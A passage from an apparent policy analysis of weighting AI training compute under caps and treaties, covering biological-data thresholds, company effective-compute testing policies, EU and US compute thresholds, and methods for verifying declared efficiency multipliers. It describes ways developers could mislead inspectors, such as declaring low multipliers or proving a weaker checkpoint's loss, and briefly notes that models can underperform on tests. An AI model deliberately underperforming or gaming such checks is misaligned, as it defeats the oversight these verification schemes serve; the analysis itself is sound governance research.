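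Models trained on a mix of biological and other data already existed when Biden signed the order. Meta's Galactica-120B was trained on scientific text and biological databases using more than 10²³ FLOP, but Epoch AI concludes that the lower threshold probably did not cover it because most of its data was not biological. By the same analysis, a general model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could include all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences as a minority of its data without triggering a reporting duty.

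A treaty could avoid the sudden jump at 50% by applying the weight only to the biological share of each run. The padded run above would then count as about 6 × 10²⁶ with or without the extra text. But the rule would sharply raise the counts of general models trained on some biological data. If a frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP included 1% biological sequences, its count would be 10²⁴ × 1,000 + 0.99 × 10²⁶, or about 1.1 × 10²⁷, eleven times the raw figure.

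Neither version covers what a language model learns about biology from textbooks and papers, because those are not sequence data. This omission matters more now than in 2023. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the thresholds at which AI companies tighten their safeguards. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds both refer to significantly helping people with some technical training who want to make known biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 4.7 and many other models would already meet its threshold for novel weapons if the wording were read at face value, but it seems to treat that wording as a poor proxy for the risk it has in mind.

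The Federation of American Scientists (2026) distinguishes general models, which widen access to existing knowledge, from specialised tools, which raise the limit of what an expert can do. AI agents increasingly combine the two. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry brief, covers agents that can run biological design tools as part of a longer task. Connecting a general model to a small protein tool requires no training, so neither model's training-compute count changes, however heavily biological data is weighted.

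### A weight, a separate limit or a direct test

A numerical weight can be applied early and with little information. The regulator needs to know the planned number of operations and the make-up of the data, but doesn't need a test for dangerous abilities. The weight itself is hard to choose. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) proposes oversight for models trained on very large amounts of biological data, but suggests a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the same as for general models, and a lower one only for especially sensitive data that is not widely accessible. Within a year of each other, the US government implied a weight of 1,000 for ordinary biological data and a group of biosecurity researchers implied a weight of 1. By comparison, the Würzburg modellers disagreed about halon-1301 by 43%. In a common total, an error as large as the one for biological data would also affect how much general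 training is allowed: at a weight of 1,000, a country that gave up one biological run of 10²⁴ FLOP could add 10²⁷ FLOP of general training.

A separate limit for biological models would confine the damage from a wrong number to those models, as the ozone treaty's separate limits on halons did for halons. The 2023 order worked this way, since its biological threshold did not affect what a company could do with general models. Governments could also revise a separate limit without reopening the general one. They would still have to define a biological model, and a compute limit would still miss small tools. Lowering the limit to cover those tools would bring in many universities, which produce most of the published models. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, argues that these tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and probably need their own policy. This favours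 a separate limit over a common total, but the limit need not be in FLOP.

Testing models directly for hazardous abilities avoids having to classify them, because a test can cover a small tool, a mixed model or an agent with access to both. The United States has chosen this approach for cyberattacks. Under Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. Participation is voluntary. Conner noted in October, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), that the administration had not published its framework, so it was unclear which models were covered.

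SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that biological ability is harder to observe and measure than hacking ability, where experts had long known which milestones to look for. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies' biological evaluations are difficult to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. In the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy examined in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the company no longer specifies in advance which test results would mean that a model had crossed a biological threshold. That leaves the decision to judgement, which an international regulator could hardly turn into a multiplier. Like other capability scores, a biological score would also be unavailable before training.

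These limitations suggest using a simple trigger before training and a test afterwards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* says that compute can pick out models for closer examination but should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. In biology, access to especially sensitive data is probably the better trigger, whatever the size of the training run. A compute threshold such as 10²³ could then serve as a backstop for unusually large biological models.

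## Regulatory and company practice: effective compute and adjustable thresholds in use

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all used effective compute to decide when to test their models for dangerous abilities. Lawmakers have preferred raw training compute, in some cases with a procedure for changing the threshold later. Neither the companies nor the lawmakers have added training runs together under one limit, so their experience is more relevant to measuring effective compute than to trading it.

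### Testing at fixed multiples

Anthropic (2023) committed to testing its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even partway through training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. It would pause training if a test showed that a model was close to a dangerous level of capability for which the company did not yet have adequate security.

A model could still become dangerous between two tests, so Anthropic planned a safety buffer. It aimed to design tests that would raise the alarm at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. If the danger begins at 6 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP, for example, the alarm should come at 10²⁶. A model tested slightly below 10²⁶ might not set off the alarm, but its next test, at four times the effective compute, would come slightly below 4 × 10²⁶, still about a third short of the danger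 level. If tests came only at every eightfold increase, the model could cross that level before its next test.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, set a shorter interval, with tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, OpenAI's framework resembles an outline by METR, which had helped Anthropic write its policy. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

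If each company's models grew 64-fold in effective compute, these intervals would require six tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. But the companies may not have meant the same thing by effective compute. OpenAI's framework uses the term without defining it, and Anthropic changed its own definition within thirteen months.

In 2023 Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvements in training techniques. It planned to track this through measures of capability such as loss on a test set. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a K-fold increase meant that a pre-trained model had improved on relevant tasks as much as the baseline model would have with K times the compute. Anthropic planned to measure this performance on a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science, related to the dangers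 it was watching for. The trigger was a fourfold increase under both definitions, but a model trained on much better coding data might reach it much sooner under the 2024 definition. Anthropic called the choice of method an open research question and said it might replace the measure.

The 2024 policy also used effective compute almost as a cap. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place, the company would not train another with equal or greater effective compute until the security was ready. The effective compute figure still excluded post-training improvements, because Anthropic had no metric for them. Instead, the company tested models again after six calendar months of such improvements.

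### Why Anthropic revised its policy

In October 2024, Anthropic doubled the calendar interval from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) also reports that one round of tests finished three days late because staff wanted more time to bring out the model's full abilities.

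Anthropic removed the sixfold buffer in the same revision. It explained that the science of evaluation was not mature enough for it to predict confidently the exact buffer it needed. In one domain, it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the buffer and had relied on observation and rough forecasts. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

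This is probably the most useful evidence from the companies' experience for anyone who wants to weight compute. To set the buffer, Anthropic had to estimate how many times more compute a model would need to go from its present ability to a specified dangerous one. In 2024 it could not do this with confidence, even with complete access to its own models and training methods. An international regulator would know less about each model and would have to produce a number that rivals accepted.

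Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July contains no effective-compute trigger. The company instead publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed, but it sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

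Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is a collective-action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on with weaker ones, the least careful companies would set the pace. It also says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. In giving these reasons, which concern its commitments in general, it does not mention effective compute.

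The idea remains in the policy's definition of a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. A footnote gives the example of a year when training compute and algorithmic efficiency each rise threefold, for an "effective scaleup" of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress would mean fitting two such years into one, for a scaleup of 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated AI research met if progress doubled in this sense, automation was plausibly a substantial cause, and even greater acceleration seemed likely to follow. It revised this threshold in April and again in July, and admits that the threshold has been hard to make measurable.

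OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, focuses on three areas of capability, one of which covers biology and chemistry. OpenAI writes in *Updating our preparedness framework* that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the situation had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. Like Anthropic's rewrite, this provision makes a company's rules depend partly on what its competitors do.

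### The European threshold

Company frameworks have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. But the laws' main numerical thresholds use raw compute.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. In the Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, lawmakers justify using training compute as one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities. They also note that developers allocate compute well in advance, so a company can know before training ends whether its model will cross the threshold.

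The threshold creates only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model that used less compute. For such decisions, Annex XIII of the Act lists these criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
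- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered businesses have access
- the number of registered end users

These include the same factors as Mehta's Effective Compute-at-Risk, which multiplies effective compute by autonomy and reach. The Act has no formula for combining them, so the Commission can consider a model's autonomy without assigning that autonomy a value in FLOP. This flexibility helps in judging a single model, but it would be little help in adding up a country's training runs.

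Article 51(3) directs the Commission to amend the threshold when developments such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make this necessary. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule that it writes and that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The Act sets no schedule or formula for these changes. Any new threshold would apply to all developers, so it can account for average progress but not for one laboratory's unusually efficient methods.

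### Which operations Europe counts

Recital 111 of the Act counts the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data as well as for pre-training, whereas Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the known scaling laws describe pre-training compute, and that developers fine-tune a model too many times to report each version. They would still have companies retest improved versions periodically.

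Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data captures a small part of the compute behind a distilled model. Generating a trillion tokens with a 500-billion-parameter teacher model takes about 2 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The recital does not mention the compute used to train the teacher, which could be a hundred times as much.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let developers estimate training compute from chip usage or the model's design, if the estimate is accurate to within 30%. An efficiency-weighted count could hardly meet that standard, because estimates of efficiency multipliers often differ severalfold.

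Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the duties of a developer only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. This threshold exempts many small firms, but it misses fine-tuning that uses 1% of the original compute and brings a tenfold compute-equivalent gain.

American states have set a higher threshold. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, uses the same figure. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions each year, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

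### Raw compute as a first filter

In their case for these laws, Heim and Koessler argue that a regulator needs a first filter to pick out a few models for closer attention before release, and preferably before training starts. Developers can estimate training compute at that stage, and companies that rent out chips can confirm the figure without seeing the training methods.

Compute also tracks a developer's resources. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, at a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100. A high threshold therefore exempts most universities and small companies, although the cost falls as chips improve.

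They accept that compute is a crude guide to risk, so they conclude that it should trigger only light, provisional duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. Other laws work similarly. EU rules for online platforms, for example, require an assessment of systemic risks once a service reaches 45 million monthly users, regardless of how harmful it is.

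In their view, effective compute would track risk better than raw compute but is much harder to measure, and a first filter has to be easy to apply early. Anthropic's difficulties with its buffer support them on this point. They also argue that raw compute is hard to game, because a developer that cuts compute without changing its methods gets a weaker model, whereas a developer might lower a model's benchmark score and keep most of its ability.

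They were responding in part to Hooker, who warned in 2024 that compute thresholds might quickly become obsolete. They thought efficiency improved gradually enough for regulators to keep up by revising the threshold. That was easier to believe in 2024, when the central estimate of efficiency gains was about 2.7× a year, than it is with Epoch AI's more recent best guess of 10×.

The case for raw compute as a filter is strong, but it also depends on mistakes doing little harm. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer runs some unnecessary tests. Under a treaty cap, the same mistake would prevent the model from being trained, and no later evaluation could correct it. The case for the filter therefore doesn't show that raw compute would make a good cap. It doesn't favour effective compute as a cap either, since effective compute would still be hard to measure.

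### How many models cross a fixed threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models fixed thresholds would cover. They assumed that AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that 30 to 40% of it would go to training released models. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest typically took about 90% of it. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, varying the growth rate, the division among sizes and the share of the largest model.

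| End of year | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, median (90% interval) | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

These are worldwide totals and include some models that the EU's rules do not cover, such as those available only in China. But the underlying database lists only notable models, so the medians may be too low. Kumar and Manning checked their method against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, which all fell within its 90% intervals. They had used data from the same years to build the model, so this is weaker support than a test on new data would be.

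The forecast makes it harder to decide whether the Commission should raise or lower its threshold. Lowering it about sevenfold every two years, to offset algorithmic progress of 2.7× a year, would add many more models to a list that is already growing quickly. Heim and Koessler consider the right direction unclear for similar reasons. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, but regulators might raise it if models above the current threshold turn out to be fairly safe, or if the threshold starts to burden small companies. A treaty that aimed to hold capability steady would leave less room for such compromises.

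### Thresholds that follow the largest run

Kumar and Manning also consider a relative threshold, which moves with the largest training run so far. In their example, a regulator would find the largest existing model every three months and cover any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. If the largest run increased from 5 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would rise from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

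The median forecasts are that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals that run from 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around a number that steady. It would not need an efficiency multiplier if better methods spread to all the large developers, because every model near the top would improve and the rule would still pick out those with the most compute. The rule works less well when developers differ in efficiency. A laboratory whose methods were twenty times as efficient as the leader's could match the leading model with a twentieth of the compute and escape the rule.

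A relative threshold also puts no limit on how capable the exempt models become. Suppose that each year the largest runs grow fourfold and efficiency improves 2.7-fold. After two years, the threshold would be 16 times as high, and each operation would achieve about 7.3 times as much. A model just below the threshold would then have about 117 times the effective compute of one just below it two years earlier. A company could also exempt its smaller models from scrutiny by training one very large model, which would raise the threshold for everyone.

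Kumar and Manning note that the choice between the two kinds of threshold depends on whether the danger comes from a model's absolute compute or its position relative to the frontier. A relative threshold makes sense if society adapts to each generation of models and the main worry is the newest ones. It makes much less sense for biological weapons, because a model that can help make them does not become safer when a larger model appears.

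A treaty could slow progress with a relative rule, such as forbidding any training run more than twice as large as the previous year's largest. Compute per run would then grow more slowly than the recent four- to fivefold a year. But the limit could still rise about a thousandfold in ten years, not counting gains from better algorithms, and the parties would have to know how much compute the largest run had actually used.

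## Verification research: checking a declared multiplier without revealing training methods

A developer that reports a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with a declared multiplier of 2 is claiming that the run used 10²⁵ operations, that it followed the procedure described, and that the reference method would have needed twice as much compute for the same result. Researchers have proposed ways to check the number of operations and have built small prototypes for checking the procedure, but almost nobody seems to have worked on checking the efficiency claim.

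A declared multiplier is hard to check partly because the proof is the training method itself, which developers guard closely. Developers also gain by declaring a multiplier that is too low. For example, a run that uses 10²⁵ FLOP and has a true multiplier of 8 should count as 8 × 10²⁵ weighted FLOP. If that is also the national limit for a year, only one such run is allowed, but declaring a multiplier of 2 would allow four.

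Ozone reporting doesn't have this problem. A company can keep its process for making CFC-113 secret, because a tonne counts as 0.8 ODP-tonnes however it was made. A laboratory can identify the chemical from a sample, and anyone can look up its weight in the treaty. The closest AI equivalent is a training run with a fully published recipe, whose multiplier anyone with enough chips could measure.

### What the treaty reviews cover

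*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists four tasks for inspectors: confirming that declared models came from the declared training, that the models, data and code have the required properties, that known data centres have accounted for all their computing, and that nobody is hiding data centres. A multiplier would presumably be one of the required properties, but the paper's examples are a maximum number of operations and a maximum score on a risk test. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually combine six kinds of evidence, from security features in chips to whistleblowers, but much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been tested against serious attempts to defeat it.

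Other reviews also concentrate on compute. Koopmanschap and Barten found that seven of the eight treaty proposals they reviewed included on-site inspectors, four included cryptographic proofs of training and three included re-running declared work. None of the categories in their tables covers the efficiency of a training method. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, examines how states could verify several possible agreements under pessimistic technical and political assumptions. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten repeat Heim and Koessler's judgement that architectures and training algorithms are hard to quantify.

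*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification. It describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and inspectors check the entries. The centre then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to complete a forbidden run. According to the paper, most of its methods will probably need years of research before they can be used.

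Some of the newest prototypes check the kind of work a chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes an external sensor that measures the current a chip draws. The researchers fitted a statistical model to recordings of permitted work. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a data centre's network traffic so that inspectors could later compare it with the declared work. These tools could help to confirm the operation count, but identifying work as training does not show how efficient the training is.

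An unknown multiplier also makes gaps in the operation count more serious. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) find that power readings alone only weakly limit hidden computing, but that re-running declared work under the strictest conditions narrows the gap to about 6% of a facility's declared capacity. For a data centre that can perform 10²⁶ operations a year, that leaves 6 × 10²⁴ operations unaccounted for. With methods ten times as efficient as the reference, those operations would count as 6 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP.

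### Small reference runs

The most direct way to check a multiplier is to train small models with both methods and compare them, as the MIT group did with transformers and LSTMs. To protect the developer's method, the runs could take place in a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes such a cluster for checking records of past training, but it could also be used to measure a multiplier.

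The developer would first give inspectors a hash of its code and data, a short string computed from the files that changes if anyone alters them. The developer would then load the files into the cluster, where software that both sides had approved would check them against the hash. The software would train small models with the developer's method, find how much compute the reference method needed to reach the same loss, and release only the ratio of the two amounts of compute.

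Suppose this gives a multiplier of 2 for a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP and 3 for one of 10²¹. The multiplier rises by half with this hundredfold increase in compute. If it keeps rising at that rate, it will be 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 6.75 at 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors who assumed a constant multiplier would use 3 and count less than half of the run's effective compute.

Small errors grow a lot over that distance. If each measurement can be off by 10%, the true values might be 2.2 and 2.7, which give 4.1 at full scale, or 1.8 and 3.3, which give 11. The table shows how larger reference runs would narrow the range, assuming the same underlying trend.

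| Sizes of the developer's small runs (FLOP) | Measured multipliers | Range at 10²⁵ FLOP | Compute for the larger pair of runs | Share of the full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ | 2.0 and 3.0 | 4.1–11 | 4 × 10²¹ | 0.04% |
| 10¹⁹ and 10²² | 2.0 and 3.7 | 5.0–9.1 | 4.7 × 10²² | 0.5% |
| 10¹⁹ and 10²³ | 2.0 and 4.5 | 5.5–8.2 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 5.5% |

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so 50 of them could do the larger pair of runs in the first row in about a day at full speed. The pair in the last row would take 200 of them a month. The actual computing needed would be several times higher, because both methods need tuning at each size.

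The ranges are also too narrow if the multiplier does not rise steadily, and the advantage of some methods does change with scale. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took about 10²¹ FLOP or less to develop. Small runs should therefore show at least part of the gain from many techniques. But Scher also notes that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly, so extrapolation could overstate a multiplier as easily as understate it.

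The developer would have a reason to tune its own method badly in the cluster, whereas the bias in some optimiser studies favours the new method. An agreed program could tune both methods instead, but it might not get the best performance from an unfamiliar one.

Even the ratio reveals something, because a rival that learns of an eightfold saving knows that such a method exists and is worth looking for. Inspectors could report a range instead, such as 4 to 8, but this would make the weight less precise. They would also have to establish that the developer used the same method in its full-scale run.

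### Training transcripts

A training transcript is a record of a run's settings, its data in the order they were used, and copies of the model saved along the way, called checkpoints. In Shavit's scheme, each chip's built-in software would occasionally save a hash of the part of the model in its memory. The developer would later have to produce a transcript of training that led to those hashes. Inspectors would check only a few stretches of the run, repeating the training from one checkpoint to the next to see whether they got roughly the same model.

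Shavit estimated that inspectors would need to carry out about 232,000 chip inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end. This assumes the world has ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector did 1,000 inspections a year, the work would take about 232 people, compared with the 280 nuclear inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

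Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested checks that need less compute. They noticed that a language model is unusually good at predicting text it has just been trained on, and that this advantage fades as training continues. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the text that the training transcript places just before it, the transcript is probably false. The main experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens with about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and others used models of up to a billion parameters. Testing 1% of the data took about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

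This check could not detect extra data that the developer had left out of the transcript. Repeating a stretch of training did reveal it, even when the developer had added only 5% more data of a different kind, but inspectors have to choose the right stretch. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own data during training. That gap matters more now that developers get large gains from reasoning training.

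Inspectors could make stricter comparisons if repeating a training run gave exactly the same numbers, but different chips round numbers differently and the small differences accumulate. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, solved this for small models by calculating with extra precision and recording how the first chip rounded certain results. They got identical results on three types of NVIDIA chip, with an image model of 23 million parameters and a GPT-2 model of 117 million. If an auditor's result differs from the developer's, they can find the step where the two runs diverged by repeatedly halving the interval, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million-step run. But the auditor must first repeat the whole run, and sees the developer's architecture and settings.

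*OPEN-1B* (2026) extends exact repetition to a model with a billion parameters. Anyone can re-run any step of its pre-training on ordinary hardware, and its developers released a checkpoint for every 100 steps. The main matrix calculations ran several times slower than in standard software. Partly for that reason, the developers used only about a tenth of the 4 trillion tokens used to train a comparable model, which implies roughly 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP of training compute. Under a cap on operations, slower calculations would require more time and chips but use little more of a developer's allowance. However, the developers of this model had no secrets to protect, since they published the data and the code.

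A transcript contains the code and settings of the full-scale run, but not the multiplier. Inspectors could require the developer to use the same code and settings in the reference runs, except for settings that have to change with size. Choi and colleagues assume that inspectors can see the data, the code and the model. To avoid giving them this access, they suggest using a jointly trusted cluster, which the reference runs would need anyway.

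### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an inspector that a calculation is correct without showing the private numbers in it. The developer first makes a cryptographic commitment, a short fingerprint of the model or data that prevents the developer from swapping in a different one later. The developer then produces a proof that the inspector can check in seconds. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured the resources each step uses and found that making the proof uses by far the most.

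The table combines figures from Xia and colleagues, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, and *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). The systems ran on different hardware with different settings, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| System | Parameters | What it proves | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | 10 million | One training step | Under 1 second |
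| Kaizen | 10.1 million | One training step | 882 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | 3–13 billion | One fine-tuning step | 122–249 seconds |
| VFT | Not reported | One fine-tuning step | 17–31 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | 1.1–1.5 billion | Loss on 512 tokens | 41–59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | Loss on 512 tokens | 131 seconds |

*VeriLoRA* (2025) covers a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. Proving a training step still takes about a thousand times as long as running it. If full training had the same overhead, proving a 90-day run would take the same chips almost 250 years.

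A proof of a small reference run might be feasible. One H100 can perform 10¹⁹ FLOP in about three hours, so with a thousandfold overhead the proof would take about four months, and more chips could shorten that. Such a proof could replace the jointly trusted cluster. However, these proof systems keep the data and the model's parameters private but not the training procedure, which the inspector has to know. The 2025 framework describes proofs that training followed "some public algorithm", and VeriLoRA checks each step against a predefined procedure. These systems could therefore protect a developer whose advantage came from better data, but not one whose advantage was a secret algorithm.

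The system from Liang and colleagues looks more promising for checking a multiplier because the developer has to prove only the result, not how it was achieved. The developer commits to a model, the auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on that text. The computing this requires does not depend on how long training took. The auditor still has to know the model's architecture, but not the training algorithm or data. So far, Liang and colleagues have estimated the total time by timing the parts of the calculation separately and adding them up.

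If inspectors had confirmed the operation count by other means, they could combine it with the proved loss to calculate the multiplier. They would use a published curve to find how much compute the reference method needs to reach that loss, then divide that figure by the compute the developer used. On the curve that the MIT group fitted for a modern transformer, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has a loss of 2.31, though that is far beyond the sizes the group tested. A model with a loss of 2.26 for the same compute would have a multiplier of 3.8, and one with a loss of 2.25 would have a multiplier of 5.2. The inspectors would therefore need to know the loss to within less than 0.01.

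That precision would take about 122 proofs of 512 tokens each, or about four and a half hours of computing for a model with 13 billion parameters. This assumes that the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of about 2.5, which is a rough guess, so the average over 62,500 tokens has a standard error of 0.01. Frontier models are much larger and would take longer, but even a few weeks of computing would be small compared with the computing needed to train one.

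Incentives are a bigger problem than precision. Liang and colleagues designed their system for developers that want to look good, so it stops them from claiming a better loss than the committed model has, but under a weighted cap a developer would want to report a worse one. It could do this by truthfully proving the loss of a model other than its best, such as an early checkpoint or a specialised copy. In published results that Liang and colleagues cite, further training on specialist text raised a model's loss on its original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63. Inspectors would have to check that the committed model was the one the full run had produced, perhaps by comparing it with the hashes the chips had saved. Pre-training loss would also not reflect any gains from post-training.

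### Secure hardware and automated code review

Some recent chips can run a program in a sealed area that the owner cannot read or alter, and can sign a statement of what they ran. This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Srivastava and colleagues warn that users lose all security guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one chip. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. It suggests adding a separate secure processor to each chip. In 2024, it estimated that one version would take less than two years to design and test.

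*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that most of the mechanisms suited to treaty verification still require research or are speculative, while those that companies could deploy now have limited use in a treaty.

With secure enough chips, a developer could prove the number of operations and show that its full-scale run used the same code as its reference runs, without revealing the code. Someone would still have to measure the code's efficiency in the reference runs and extrapolate to full scale, which would introduce errors.

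Scher's work comes closest to judging the methods themselves, though it concerns a different kind of rule, a ban on research into better AI algorithms. Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms states could use to verify such a ban. One is to have an AI system review the code for every large training run on monitored chips. The system would report only whether the code contained a new method of a restricted kind, and would keep the details from human inspectors.

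A similar reviewer could sort training runs by method. If it recognised every important technique in a run, it could look up the corresponding weight in the treaty. If it found an unfamiliar technique, it could order reference runs. Inspectors would need assurance that the developer had submitted the code it used, and that nobody could trick the reviewer. Scher thinks improvements in training data could be hard to detect, and that states would struggle even to define them.

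### Test results

Inspectors can also estimate a multiplier by testing the finished model. Suppose a developer reports 10²⁵ FLOP and a multiplier of 2, but its model does as well on a broad set of tests as models that other developers trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and ordinary methods. That suggests a multiplier of about 10, and the developer doesn't have to disclose its training method.

A high test score is strong evidence that a low declared multiplier is wrong, provided that the test questions did not leak. Because models can underperform on tests, a low score only weakly supports such a declaration. If a company sells its model, inspectors can also compare the declared multiplier with what the model does for customers, but they cannot make this comparison for a model that a government keeps secret.

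Scher suggests treating unexplained gains in capability as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation, partly because researchers cannot reliably predict what a given amount of training will produce. The same caution applies to declared multipliers. Inspectors whose estimates were as uncertain as those from benchmark data could probably challenge a declared multiplier of 2 if they estimated 20, but not if they estimated 3.

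### A high default multiplier

All these checks leave inspectors to find out what the developer already knows. A rule like the ozone treaty's for poorly measured HCFCs would instead give every large run a high starting multiplier, which the developer could lower by providing evidence.

Suppose the default multiplier is 10. A developer with a true multiplier of 3 would have a strong reason to cooperate, because its run of 10²⁵ FLOP would be counted as 10²⁶ if it disclosed nothing and as 3 × 10²⁵ if it proved its multiplier. A developer with a true multiplier of 20 would disclose nothing and be counted at half its effective compute. The default therefore has to be at least as high as the best developer's multiplier, which may not be known outside that company. If developers' own techniques differ by up to 61-fold, by one estimate, a safe default might be around 60. Under a cap of 10²⁶ weighted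 FLOP, a developer that kept its methods secret could then train with only 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A high default weight would burden developers with ordinary methods less if the treaty listed weights for published recipes. A developer using one of them would only have to show that its run followed the recipe, which might eventually be possible with transcripts or secure hardware. The method would then determine the weight, much as the chemical does for a company making CFC-113. But the developer would have to prove that it had added nothing secret, so inspectors would need to check the code and data of the actual run, not just a sample the developer had chosen.

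A developer with a secret method would have to use reference runs. If the treaty set the weight at the top of the measured range, the developer in the earlier example would get a weight of 11 after the smallest set of runs and 8.2 after the largest. The extra runs would take 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP and would lower the count for a full training run of 10²⁵ FLOP by about 2.9 × 10²⁵ weighted FLOP. Most developers would probably think that worthwhile, unless they doubted that the cluster could keep their methods secret.

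## Scaling-law and treaty analysis: whether weighted AI units could be exchanged within groups

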